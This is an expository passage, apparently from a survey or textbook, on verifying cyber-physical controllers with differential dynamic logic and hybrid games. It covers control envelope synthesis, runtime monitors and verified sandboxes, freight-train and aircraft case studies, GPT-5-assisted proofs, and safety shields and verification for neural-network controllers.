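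`I = ⟨( (act₁ ∪ … ∪ actₙ); plantᵈ )×⟩ safe`

`Gᵢ = ⟨actᵢ; plantᵈ⟩ I`

I is Angel's winning region, and Gᵢ permits an action if the action keeps her in that region until her next turn, no matter when that turn comes.

A car cannot solve a game every half second to find out whether it may accelerate, so CESAR looks for formulas of plain arithmetic that the car can check instead. The game's loop makes these formulas hard to compute, so CESAR simplifies the game by removing some of the controller's options. This can only shrink the region from which the controller can win, so the result may be too cautious but is never unsafe.

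In the simplest version, Angel must pick one action and keep to it forever. If repeating a command has the same effect as giving it once, as with a := −B, the loop reduces to a single motion of unlimited length. For the train, which has to stop before the point e, this gives the condition e − p > v²/2B, where p is the train's position. The guard on acceleration is then the familiar χ.

Sticking to one action is not always enough. In another example, a robot moves through a corridor with a corner and can only go left or down, at speed V. Going down is safe forever in the vertical part of the corridor. In the horizontal part, the robot must go left until it reaches the vertical passage and then turn, because there is a dead end beyond the passage. CESAR handles this by letting the controller switch actions up to n times before settling on one. At each switch, Angel chooses the time θ at which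 she wants to act again, but the environment may delay her by up to T seconds.

In the corridor, one switch adds the horizontal part up to the far side of the passage, if VT is less than the passage's width. If the passage is 2 metres wide and T is half a second, a robot moving at 3 metres per second covers at most 1.5 metres between decisions and cannot miss the turn. At 5 metres per second, it might pass the turn before its next decision. A second switch adds no states here, and Kabra and colleagues prove that if one extra switch adds none, further switches won't either. In some systems no finite number of switches is enough, and they mention a car that has to circle a race track at constant speed and so can never stop steering.

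The result is the best possible if the environment can win from every state outside I, because I is then, by determinacy, exactly the controller's winning region. Playing out a few rounds settles only the states from which a violation is close. For the rest, the proof compares two copies of the system side by side, one that always takes a particular action, such as braking, and one that may do anything. If the first copy's safety margin is never smaller than the second's, that action is the controller's best defence. When that action is braking, an environment that can defeat constant braking can defeat every other controller.

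On eight benchmarks, CESAR produced an envelope in under a minute each:

| Benchmark | Finding the envelope | Checking it in KeYmaera X | Needs switching | Shown to be optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 14 s | 9 s | no | yes |
| Sled | 20 s | 8 s | no | yes |
| Intersection | 49 s | 44 s | no | yes |
| Parachute | 46 s | 8 s | no | no |
| Curvebot | 26 s | 9 s | no | no |
| Coolant | 49 s | 20 s | yes | yes |
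| Corridor | 20 s | 8 s | yes | yes |
| Power station | 26 s | 17 s | yes | yes |

The parachute and the curvebot have differential equations that CESAR cannot solve exactly, so it uses differential invariants and may leave out some safe states. The researchers carried out the optimality tests by hand. The method spends the most time simplifying formulas about real numbers. On one benchmark, simplifying early and often cut the time from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

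### A formula for each part of the game

CESAR's template has one loop, a fixed list of actions and a safety goal. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* extends the idea to every game that dGL can express, including those in which the controller must reach a goal. Kabra and colleagues attach a formula to each part of a game. The formula describes states from which Angel can win if play has reached that part. They call the collection of formulas a *subvalue map*, after the value functions of reinforcement learning, which rate how good each state is.

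Their small example is the game from an earlier section in which Angel has to keep x positive while Demon decides how long x moves at the rate v:

`( ((v := v + a)* ∪ (v := v − 1; a := *)); {x′ = v}ᵈ )×`

The map for this game is

| Part that comes next | States from which Angel can win |
|---|---|
| end of the game | x > 0 |
| Demon's motion | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 |
| her free choice of a | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 |
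| right branch, starting with v := v − 1 | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 1 |
| one more v := v + a in the left branch | x > 0 ∧ (v + a ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |
| left branch | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |
| choice between the branches | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |
| whole game | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |

The algorithm works backwards. Before Demon's motion, v must be at least 0 so that x stays positive however long he lets the motion run. Before v := v − 1, v must therefore be at least 1. For the loops, the algorithm has to guess. In the left branch, it replaces n repetitions of v := v + a with the single step v := v + an, lets n be any non-negative real number, and simplifies. Since a real loop runs a whole number of times, the algorithm then checks that the guess also works for the original loop.

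Angel may make any move that leads to a state the table allows for the next part. Suppose x is 2, v is 1 and a is −1. She may take the right branch, which lowers v to 0 and lets her set a to anything. Or she may take the left branch, where she can stop at once or lower v to 0, but must not lower it again. If she also wants x to grow slowly, for example, she can choose among these moves with that in mind without endangering her main goal.

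Each formula in the map has to imply that Angel can win the rest of the game from that point. Otherwise, following the map may lose the game. A map with "false" for both branches meets this condition trivially, but it leaves her with no move. An *inductive* subvalue map also has to rule this out. In the example, the formula for the choice has to imply that the formula for at least one branch holds.

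Angel must not repeat her own loop forever. The map does not fix the number of rounds in advance and may allow any number, as long as she can always leave after finitely many more without breaking the map's rules.

dGL can also state that the whole envelope is safe. One hands all of Angel's choices to Demon, on the condition that he obeys the map, and claims that x > 0 still holds at the end. If even an adversary cannot lose the game for her within these rules, then every controller that follows the map wins.

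Kabra and colleagues prove that every game has a *maximal* map, which permits every move that keeps a win possible. For each part of the game, it gives Angel's exact winning region for the remaining play. Like CESAR's best solution, this map may require solving a game at every decision. They therefore designed their algorithm to look for formulas that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, though these may rule out some safe moves. They tested the algorithm on examples from several classes of control problem, benchmarks from the literature and automatically generated games.

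The algorithm still depends on good guesses for loops. It found no envelope for any of the five harder problems that the group assembled later, although custom rules for each problem might have helped.

### Letting a language model propose the proof

Kabra and colleagues (2026) gave those five problems to GPT-5, an older language model from OpenAI, and let it use KeYmaera X. The first is the earlier game about predators and prey. The second is a train with air brakes, whose force builds up gradually as pressure leaks from the pipes. In the third, a chemical reaction must not overheat however Demon switches it on and off, so safety depends on how much of each reactant goes in at the start. The fourth is a nuclear plant's cooling system, which has to absorb enough heat by a deadline without using too much coolant. The fifth is a pair of coupled oscillators whose positions must never add up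 to more than a given limit.

The model first describes who controls which action in the game and how the system behaves in different regions. It then proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where the proof got stuck, and the model summarizes what it has learned and what to try next. These three steps repeat, with each new proposal starting from the summary instead of the full record of failed attempts.

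The loop proved all five claims, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation proved. When the researchers replaced the summaries with a list of all earlier scripts and their outcomes, GPT-5 proved only the claims about the reaction and the oscillators. The sample is small, and the researchers designed the problems to be hard for existing tools, but a human expert had needed about three days to prove the cooling system's claim by hand.

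The group then removed some of the assumptions from the problems and asked for an envelope in the form of a subvalue map, with a short description of the desired strategy. The program works backwards through the game and computes the easy formulas itself. It prompts GPT-5 to guess the formulas for loops, motions and choices, and checks each guess with the arithmetic solver Z3 or with KeYmaera X. If a check fails, GPT-5 selects either a longer proof attempt or a revision of an earlier guess. The program produced correct envelopes for four of the five problems. When the researchers replaced both options with simple retries, it produced correct envelopes for only two.

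| Problem | Cost of proof runs | Time for proof runs | Cost of envelope runs | Time for envelope runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | $15.60 | 121 min | $2.80 | 24 min |
| Train | $12.20 | 75 min | $5.50 | 41 min |
| Chemical reaction | $5.70 | 48 min | $0.70 | 7 min |
| Cooling system | $12.70 | 87 min | $10.00 | 84 min |
| Oscillators | $8.80 | 68 min | $0.70 | 6 min |

The proof costs are totals for two sets of four parallel runs, each with a limit of $12. A set ended when one of its runs found a proof. For predators and prey, the first set spent its whole budget without finding one. The limit for envelopes was $10. The cooling system used all of it, so the cooling system is evidently the problem that failed.

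### The proof about predators and prey

As before, Angel, the forest department, adds just enough animals to bring both populations to equilibrium. With p and q for the numbers of prey and predators that she adds, the game is

`( p := *; ?p ≥ 0; q := *; ?q ≥ 0; x := x + p; y := y + q; {x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = dxy − gy}ᵈ )×`

and she has to end with x ≥ x_min and y ≥ y_min. GPT-5's script has 49 lines. It starts with an invariant for the loop:

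`x_min ≤ x ≤ g/d ∧ y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b`

together with the assumption that a, b, d and g are positive. The invariant holds at the start because the claim assumes it, and it implies the goal. What remains is to show that Angel can restore it in one round.

The script supplies p = g/d − x and q = a/b − y for her two choices. The invariant guarantees that both are non-negative, so she passes the tests. Adding p to x and q to y gives x = g/d and y = a/b. For example, if the equilibrium is at 50 prey and 10 predators and the forest has 40 prey and 6 predators, she adds 10 prey and 4 predators.

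The script still has to prove that the populations stay there during a motion of any length. The usual differential invariant rule does not apply directly. To show that dx − g stays at zero, it would require the derivative to be zero throughout the domain, and away from the equilibrium the derivative is not zero. GPT-5 used a rarer rule, the *differential radical invariant*, which looks at the derivatives only at the start of the motion but also considers higher ones. Write h₁ for dx − g and h₂ for a − by. Then

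`h₁′ = d·x·h₂ and h₂′ = −b·y·h₁`

At the equilibrium, h₁ and h₂ are zero, so their derivatives are zero. Differentiating again gives only terms that contain h₁ or h₂, so all higher derivatives are also zero and both quantities stay at zero. The higher derivatives are needed to exclude cases like the earlier counterexample with x′ = 1, where the first derivative of x² is zero at x = 0 but the second is 2.

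Finally, the script uses a differential cut to add x = g/d and y = a/b to the domain. The populations then stay above their minimums because this equilibrium is above them. The script also introduces the fact 1 = 1 in several steps to get around a bug in KeYmaera X that blocks a valid step.

### What a wrong proposal can do

KeYmaera X's kernel checks every proof step, so it should catch an error even in a convincing proof from a language model. If GPT-5 had proposed adding one animal too many, the script would have reached a claim about the motion that it could not prove, and the attempt would have failed. A bad guess for an envelope also fails its check. The model's errors therefore waste time and money, but they could lead to a false theorem only if the checking software were faulty.

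The checks cover only the formula as written. In the forest model, Angel can add 3.7 animals, knows the exact size of both populations, and brings them precisely to equilibrium. The claim allows the minimums to equal the equilibrium values. In that case, a miscount by a single animal starts an oscillation that takes a population below its minimum, and nothing in the proof shows this risk.

A correct formula can also be easier to satisfy than it looks. In the oscillator problem, Angel sets the initial positions and velocities. The equations are nonlinear, but she wins by setting all four values to zero, because oscillators at rest stay at rest. The researchers wanted the envelope to describe a more specific strategy, in which the two oscillators move in opposite directions so that their positions cancel out. The prover cannot check whether a formula matches a request in words. When the researchers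 left out the initial analysis and planning, GPT-5 produced three verified envelopes, but one described a different strategy than they had requested.

The checks also don't show that an envelope is as permissive as it could be. The forest envelope applies only if neither population starts above its equilibrium value. Yet if the minimums are far below the equilibrium and the prey start slightly above it, the populations oscillate only a little, and the department can keep both safe by adding no animals. The envelope excludes these states although Angel can win from them. The request was to reach equilibrium as soon as possible, which she can't do from these states because she can't remove animals.

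## Carrying a proof over to a running system

The proof behind a control envelope is about a model, and a real car can depart from that model in two ways. Its software may choose an action outside the envelope, or the car may move in a way that the differential equation rules out, for example because the road is icy. In the game, the first means that Angel, the controller, abandons her winning strategy, and the second means that Demon, the environment, breaks his rules. Demon loses the game at once if he breaks a rule, but a real car on an icy road keeps sliding.

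*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses both problems by checking the system while it runs. It turns a proved dL model into *monitors*, formulas that compare successive measurements. An engineer who started from a game can first inline the winning strategy or write down an envelope, then apply the method to the resulting dL model.

### From a rule to a check at run time

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the method with a car that is simple enough to treat by hand. The car is at position p on a line and must keep p > 0, as if there were a wall at 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, which no real car can do, and runs at least once every T seconds. A negative velocity takes the car towards the wall. The controller and the motion are

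`ctrl = v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0`

`motion = {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}`

and the safety claim is

`T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; motion)*] p > 0`

The invariant is p > 0. After s seconds the car is at p + sv. If v is not negative, this is at least p. If v is negative, the lowest value occurs at s = T, and the test p + Tv > 0 keeps that value positive.

The software in the car may be thousands of lines long and contain no such test. But one can observe the values before it runs (p, v and t) and the values it leaves behind (p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺). The monitor has to determine whether the controller in the model could have produced the same change. The safety claim uses the operator [α], which covers all runs. This question needs ⟨α⟩, because a single matching run is enough:

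`⟨v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

The axioms for programs simplify this formula step by step:

1. The free assignment becomes "there is a v": `∃v ⟨?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`.
2. The test becomes a condition: `∃v (p + Tv > 0 ∧ ⟨t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺))`.
3. The assignment replaces t by 0: `∃v (p + Tv > 0 ∧ p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺)`.
4. The only v that can satisfy this is v⁺, which leaves `p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ p⁺ = p ∧ t⁺ = 0`.

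The method also requires that the motion can start, which here means 0 ≤ T, and the precondition already guarantees that.

The final formula contains no program and no quantifier, so a processor can evaluate it with a little arithmetic. Its first part applies the old rule to the new velocity. The other two parts, which are easy to forget when writing such a check by hand, require that the controller leave the measured position unchanged and reset the clock. Violating either requirement would make every later check unreliable.

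Suppose T is half a second and the car is 10 metres from the wall. The monitor then accepts any velocity above −20 metres per second. It accepts −18 and rejects −22, and it does so before the command reaches the motor. The same steps turn the model of the car at the red light into

`(a⁺ = −b ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ χ)) ∧ x⁺ = x ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ t⁺ = 0`

together with conditions on the domain of the motion.

KeYmaera X carries out these steps automatically and proves that the result is correct. For a model of a ground robot avoiding obstacles, Mitsch and Platzer report that this took 23 seconds and produced a formula with 108 operators.

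### Checking the motion as well

The formula above is a *controller monitor*. It compares the values before and after the controller runs, so it cannot detect that the car moves differently from what the controller commanded. A *model monitor* covers a whole round. Asking the same question about `ctrl; motion` gives

`p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ p⁺ = p + v⁺t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T`

where p⁺ is now the position at the start of the next round. If the controller chose −18 at 10 metres and half a second has passed, the car should be at 1 metre. A reading of 0.6 metres violates the formula. So does a round that lasted 0.6 seconds, because the controller ran too late.

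Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system is safe at every check if it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition and every pair of successive measurements passes the model monitor. Each pair that passes matches a run of the model. These runs join end to end into one longer run, which is safe because the safety proof covers every run of the model.

A model monitor notices a deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks whether a command would still be safe if the motion deviated from the model by a limited amount. If the car's true velocity can differ from the command by up to δ, the condition becomes

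`p + T(v⁺ − δ) > 0`

With δ = 1, a car 10 metres from the wall must approach it at less than 19 metres per second instead of less than 20.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| controller | before a command takes effect | a command outside the envelope | motion that differs from the model |
| model | at the start of the next round | motion or delays that the model excludes | a deviation that has not happened yet |
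| prediction | before a command takes effect | a command that a limited deviation could make unsafe | deviations beyond the limit |

A monitor that checked only the safety condition, p > 0, would be simpler, but it would detect a crash only after it happened. Checking only the invariant would also detect the problem too late, because once the invariant fails, the proof no longer covers the fallback.

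### What happens when a check fails

If the controller monitor rejects a command, the software replaces it with a *fallback*, an action that passes the monitor in every state where the invariant holds. For the car at the wall, v := 0 works because p + T·0 is p. The safety proof covers the fallback like any other permitted action, so a faulty controller cannot make the car unsafe as long as the model of the physics is accurate.

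A failed check by the model monitor is more serious. The software can still start the fallback, but the proof that the fallback is safe relies on the differential equation that the motion has just violated.

Mitsch and Platzer show both situations in a simulation of a water tank with a maximum level m of 1. The controller runs every ε = 2 seconds and may let water in at a rate of at most (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level. They gave the controller a faulty rule that lets in too much water. After four seconds the controller monitor rejected a command, and the fallback drained the tank. Between seconds 12 and 14, extra water flowed in at a rate of 1/20 per second. The controller monitor could not detect this because the commands were fine. The model monitor detected it at second 14, while the tank still had enough room for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

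### From real numbers to machine code

A monitor is a formula about real numbers, but a processor works with a limited number of digits, so a rounding error in p + Tv⁺ could turn a small negative number into a positive one. The monitor would then accept an unsafe command. A compiler bug could have the same effect. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a pipeline that proves both the arithmetic and the compilation correct, from the dL model down to the machine code.

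Their example is a ground robot at distance d from an obstacle. The robot may always stop, and it may drive at any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, where ε is the longest time between two decisions. They prove that d ≥ 0, meaning that the robot never drives into the obstacle. The proof uses only dL.

VeriPhy wraps an arbitrary controller in a *sandbox*, a program that repeats the following steps:

1. Run the untrusted controller on the latest measurements.
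2. Evaluate the controller monitor, and replace the command with the fallback unless the monitor definitely accepts it.
3. Send the command to the motors.
4. Read the sensors again and check the motion.

The sandbox represents each real number by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. With V = 25 centimetres per second and ε = 0.22 seconds, the robot needs a distance of at least 5.5 centimetres to keep driving. If the computed bounds on the distance are 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres, the result is unknown, and the sandbox uses the fallback. Rounding can therefore make the robot stop unnecessarily but cannot make the monitor accept an unsafe command.

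The check on the motion is looser than the model monitor described above. No real robot follows d⁺ = d − vt⁺ exactly, so demanding equality would cause constant false alarms. The sandbox requires only that the round has not lasted too long and that

`d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)`

which means that enough distance remains for the rest of the round. The safety proof needs no more than this.

A verified compiler, CakeML, then translates the sandbox into machine code for ordinary processors. The final theorem is that the real system is in a safe state if the sensors and drivers work as specified, the program has not run out of memory and the check on the motion has not failed. This result still depends on trusting several components, including the arithmetic solver, a parser and some definitions translated by hand between two proof assistants. The untrusted controller must also not be able to write to the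 sandbox's memory.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small commercial robot with a laser distance sensor, starting it 75 centimetres from an obstacle. They used two controllers, a correct one and a deliberately faulty one that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 centimetres. The model's assumption that the robot can stop instantly was nearly true, because it needed only about 2.5 centimetres to stop from full speed. The test shows that the sandbox catches a planted fault without stopping the robot too early, but it did not uncover a previously unknown fault.

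*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page by Rose Bohrer, describes later work that rebuilt this approach on constructive hybrid games to make it more robust and support more kinds of models.

### Freight trains

The most detailed of these applications is to freight train braking. The US Federal Railroad Administration's model of train motion includes slopes, curves, rolling and air resistance, and air brakes whose force builds up gradually as the pressure changes along the train. According to Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, earlier proofs about trains each left out at least two of these effects. They warn that a controller with a correct proof can be unsafe on a real railway if the proof ignores slopes or the gradual build-up of brake force.

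Their controller must keep the train's position p short of e, the point up to which it has permission to travel. In each round, it computes an upper bound on the distance the train would need if it accelerated for T more seconds and then braked. If more track than that is left, it may accelerate freely, and otherwise it must brake. The simplest version of the rule is

`e − p > vT + (A + S)T²/2 + (v + (A + S)T)²/(2(B − S))`

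where A is the engine's greatest acceleration, B the braking power and S the acceleration on the steepest permitted descent. This is the familiar condition χ, adjusted for a slope that always works against the controller.

The rule is safe but makes trains brake early, so Kabra and colleagues refined it in three steps. The first uses the slope at the train's current position, since slopes change only gradually along a track. How much the slope can change in one round depends on the train's speed, which in turn depends on the slope. To avoid this circularity, they compute a rough upper bound on the speed from the steepest slope and use it to bound the actual slope. The second step accounts for the air brakes, and the third for resistance. They proved in KeYmaera X, using only dL, that no version lets the train pass e.

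In simulations, they compared the verified controller with an existing braking algorithm, which predicts the stopping distance by numerical integration and then adds a safety offset. The table gives the results for a loaded 77-car train in a valley and on a crest.

| Controller | Stopping point in the valley | Stopping point on the crest |
|---|---|---|
| existing algorithm with its offset | 2,021 feet short | 1,539 feet short |
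| existing algorithm without its offset | 9 feet too far | 14 feet too far |
| verified controller | 332 feet short | 528 feet short |

The fault lies in the numerical prediction, which underestimated the stopping distance in the valley for 19 of the 400 endpoints the researchers tried. In the example, the offset compensated for this but made the train stop more than 2,000 feet early, when the performance target allows 1,000. The results show that the algorithm's safety depends on a large enough offset, which its designers have to estimate. They do not show that any train in service would overshoot, since the overshoots occurred only in simulation, after the researchers had removed the offset.

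A monitor derived from the verified model also detected the problem early enough for braking to prevent the overshoot. In the valley, it gave a warning at 5,368 feet, exactly where the verified controller starts to brake.

In the simulation on the crest, the verified controller stopped the train in time, but the theorem did not guarantee that it would. The proof assumes that the locomotives can hold the train on the steepest slope without the air brakes, and in this simulation they could not.

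*Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), a short account of the project, also reports no overshoot in any scenario the researchers checked. Its author says one goal for further work is to close the gap between this research and what industry would find useful.

### Aircraft and a factory robot

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and advise them to climb or descend. The advice comes from a large table that a computer has optimised in advance. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a dL proof about ACAS X. Their model describes the vertical motion of an aircraft whose pilot follows the advice, while the other aircraft keeps its course. They proved that, in this model, the two aircraft never come within a set horizontal and vertical distance of each other at the same time.

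The proof gives conditions under which each piece of advice is safe. The group compared these conditions with the table in the version of ACAS X then under development and found situations where the system's advice conflicted with them. Such a conflict is a reason to examine the table more closely, but whether it would lead to a collision depends on what the pilots do next.

The factory robot that Jan-David Quesel and Platzer verified in 2012 is a true two-player example. The robot has to stay safe and reach a goal, while the factory can independently interfere with its movements. The proof uses differential dynamic game logic, their logic with advance notice. It concerns a model of a scenario, so there was no existing product to find faults in.

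The factory robot is an exception. The proofs about freight trains, ACAS X and the ground robot are one-player proofs, as are those in the five case studies Mitsch and Platzer used to evaluate ModelPlex. Proofs in the two-player logic have so far mostly been about examples researchers designed themselves, such as the five problems Kabra and colleagues gave to a language model.

This matters less for safety than one might expect, because a dL proof already covers the worst-case delays, slopes and behavior of other drivers. The two-player logic is needed when the control rule is still unknown, as in CESAR, or when the controller has to reach a goal against opposition, as with the factory robot.

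### What a guarantee assumes

Even with a correct proof and correct code, the guarantee holds only under certain assumptions:

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Can a monitor detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The equations and their bounds are right | the road is steeper than the model allows | yes, but only after the motion has changed |
| The sensors are accurate enough | every distance reading is two metres too long | not from these readings alone |
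| The controller runs on time | a round lasts 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5 | yes, if the clock is right |
| The safety property is the right one | a train stops in time but derails in a curve | no |
| The system starts in a safe state | a train starts on a slope where its engine cannot hold it | yes, if the software checks the precondition |

The model monitor does not detect the sensor error in the table because it compares one reading with the next. If every reading for the car at the wall is two metres too long, p and p⁺ are off by the same amount, so p⁺ = p + v⁺t⁺ still holds. The controller monitor then accepts commands that could take the car up to two metres past the wall. A second, independent sensor could reveal the error.

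Timing affects the controller's design as well as its operation. In their proof about the European Train Control System, Platzer and Quesel point out that a rule can be correct for a controller that reacts instantly but fail for one that reads its sensors at intervals. The parameters then need tighter limits.

Measurements can check every assumption except the choice of safety property. The freight-train proof shows that the train does not pass e. It treats curves only as a source of resistance, so it does not limit how fast a train may go through them.

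### "The proof is only about a model"

All these theorems concern equations, and nobody has proved anything about a real train. Mitsch and Platzer remark that a perfect model of a physical system will never exist. There are three ways to narrow the gap between the model and the real system.

Engineers can leave the parameters symbolic. The freight-train proof does not assume a particular weight, braking power or track. It covers every track whose slopes and curves stay within the stated bounds, so a railway can insert its own values without a new proof. The railway still has to measure those values correctly, and the equations must have the right form. If brakes fade as they heat up and the model omits this, no constant braking power will describe them exactly, though a low enough value may be a safe bound.

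They can also build errors into the model. For the water tank, Mitsch and Platzer allow the measured level x_s to be wrong by up to u, the actual flow to exceed the commanded flow by a factor d, and the clock to run slow by a fraction c. The permitted inflow is then

`f ≤ (m − x_s − u)(1 − c)/(dε)`

Under the ideal model, a controller that runs every two seconds could let up to 1 litre per second into a 10-litre tank that contains 8 litres. If the level reading can be off by 0.2 litres, the flow can be 10% too high and the clock can be 5% slow, the limit falls to about 0.78 litres per second. The proof covers every combination of errors within these bounds, but doesn't cover larger errors.

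Finally, monitors check whether the model fits the current journey. This is easier than showing that the model fits every journey, and a computer can do it while the system runs. But the monitors check only the moments when the sensors take readings. Without a limit on how far the real motion can stray from the model, a violation could still occur between two readings.

None of this replaces evidence that the model is accurate. A safety proof that uses the model cannot supply that evidence, because it assumes the model is accurate. In its guidance on automatic train control, the Federal Railroad Administration says it will accept laboratory modelling of braking instead of live field tests only if the model's accuracy has been demonstrated and the agency is satisfied with its validation (Lauby 2020, *PTC Technical Bulletin PTC 14 03*).

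The model monitor can also detect a violation too late. Suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall and its controller commands −18 metres per second. The controller monitor accepts this, since the car should still be 1 metre from the wall after half a second. But a fault in the motor makes the car move at −22. At the next reading it is 1 metre past the wall, so the model monitor reports the violation only after the crash. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that software can then only make a best effort, with no guarantee.

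A prediction monitor with δ = 4 would have rejected the command, because it permits only velocities above −16 at that distance. With δ = 1, it would have accepted −18 and the car would have crashed. A larger δ protects against worse faults but makes the car slower on every journey, even when the motor works perfectly. The engineer has to choose δ based on tests and experience with the real motor.

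## Learned controllers: shields and network verification

A monitor checks a controller's actions regardless of how the controller chooses them, so it works for a neural network as well as for a handwritten program. Engineers often train such networks by *reinforcement learning*. The network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase a numerical reward. This suits goals that are hard to program, such as comfort or fuel economy, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In the game, Angel is still the controller and Demon is still the environment, but Angel's strategy is now learned instead of written by hand.

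### Why a network resists proof

A typical network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. dL can express this. A neuron with inputs p and v, weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c is

`h := w₁p + w₂v + c; (?h ≥ 0 ∪ (?h < 0; h := 0))`

One could therefore write a whole network into the model in place of the controller. But each neuron doubles the number of cases, so 270 neurons give up to 2²⁷⁰ (about 2 × 10⁸¹) combinations. Most of them can never occur, but the prover still has to rule them out.

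In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) gave six general-purpose solvers a safety question about a cruise-control network with 256 neurons. Mathematica ran out of memory, three solvers had found no answer after 12 hours, and the other two returned "unknown".

A human prover would also have trouble. In the car program, the test χ protects the braking distance, which suggests the invariant. The numbers inside a network have no such readable meaning. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that this prevents anyone from splitting a network into parts and reasoning about them one at a time.

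Both main approaches avoid this problem by starting from a control envelope already proved safe. They then only need to ensure that the network's actions stay inside it. A *shield* enforces this while the system runs, and network verification proves it beforehand.

### Learning inside an envelope

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions before each decision. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, build such a filter from a dL proof, so that it also covers continuous motion. They call their method *justified speculative control*. Each step of learning goes as follows:

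1. The model monitor checks whether the last movement fits the differential equations.
2. If it does, the controller monitor removes every action outside the envelope, and the learner chooses from the rest.
3. If it doesn't, the learner may choose any action.
4. The system carries out the action, and the learning algorithm updates the controller.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment always moves as the model allows, every state the learner visits is safe. This holds from the first step of training, when the learner's actions are more or less random.

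They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can speed up, slow down or hold its speed relative to the car ahead. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from each of 12,848 starting states:

| Training | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the shield | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| without the shield | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

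The shield prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts. It also led to more steady following, which Fulton and Platzer take as a sign of more efficient learning. But a shield only rules out bad actions, so the learner still has to find good ones, and even the shielded controller lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states.

Step 3 is the debatable part, because it removes all restrictions just when something has gone wrong. Fulton and Platzer remove them because the proof no longer covers the "safe" actions once the environment has departed from the model. One could reply that braking is still a better guess than an arbitrary action.

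In a second experiment, the gap between the cars shrank by two units at random, with a probability of 5%. The shielded controller crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the unshielded one, though no theorem covers this case. When the probability was 50%, a variant that rewards the learner for returning to modelled behaviour did slightly better, crashing from 34 states instead of 41.

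The method also needs the state as a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this dependence on handcrafted state descriptions a major drawback, since many learners work from camera images.

### Proving the network before it drives

Teuber and colleagues call their alternative VerSAILLE. It takes a proved dL model with its invariant and its controller monitor, and requires that the network g satisfy

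`invariant(state) → monitor(state, g(state))`

in every state. For the car at the wall from the previous section, where g chooses the velocity from the position p, this is

`p > 0 → p + T·g(p) > 0`

Suppose T is half a second and the network has a single neuron, with g(p) = −max(0, 3p − 4). Up to p = 4/3, the neuron outputs zero and the car stands still, which is safe. Beyond that, p + g(p)/2 equals 2 − p/2, which is positive only if p is less than 4. The network therefore drives safely within 4 metres of the wall but too fast from 4 metres onwards. At 10 metres, it outputs −26 metres per second, although the monitor allows only velocities above −20. Halving the weight and the constant gives g(p) = −max(0, 1.5p − 2), which satisfies the monitor at every distance.

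The condition concerns a single decision, so checking it doesn't require analyzing the network's behavior over time. It still implies safety for unlimited time, by the same induction as the envelope's own proof. Wherever the invariant holds, the envelope allows the network's action, so the invariant still holds at the next decision.

Other tools compute which states the network and the physics can reach together within a fixed time. Their approximation errors make it impractical to guarantee safety for unlimited time. In Teuber and colleagues' comparison, the only such tool to succeed needed 711 seconds to prove that a cruise controller was safe for a tenth of a second when starting from 0.009% of the states.

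Checking the condition takes a special verifier, because ordinary ones accept only linear constraints and braking distances contain v². Teuber and colleagues built one called NCubeV (N3V in their paper). It replaces each curved boundary with straight pieces that enclose it and divides the input space into tiles. An ordinary verifier then searches each tile for violations. The network behaves like a linear formula in the region around each violation found, so an arithmetic solver can check whether the violation is real or comes from the straightened boundary.

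For networks of the kind described above, the method is sound and complete, meaning it reports a violation exactly when one exists. One question about aircraft would have split into as many as 39 trillion cases, but NCubeV used the tiles to reduce them to about 19,000 queries.

### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

The evaluation of VerSAILLE covered three systems. In the cruise-control example, NCubeV took 47 to 300 seconds per run. It found that the 256-neuron network produced unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. The researchers then retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. NCubeV proved the retrained network safe except at very small distances, which an emergency brake can cover.

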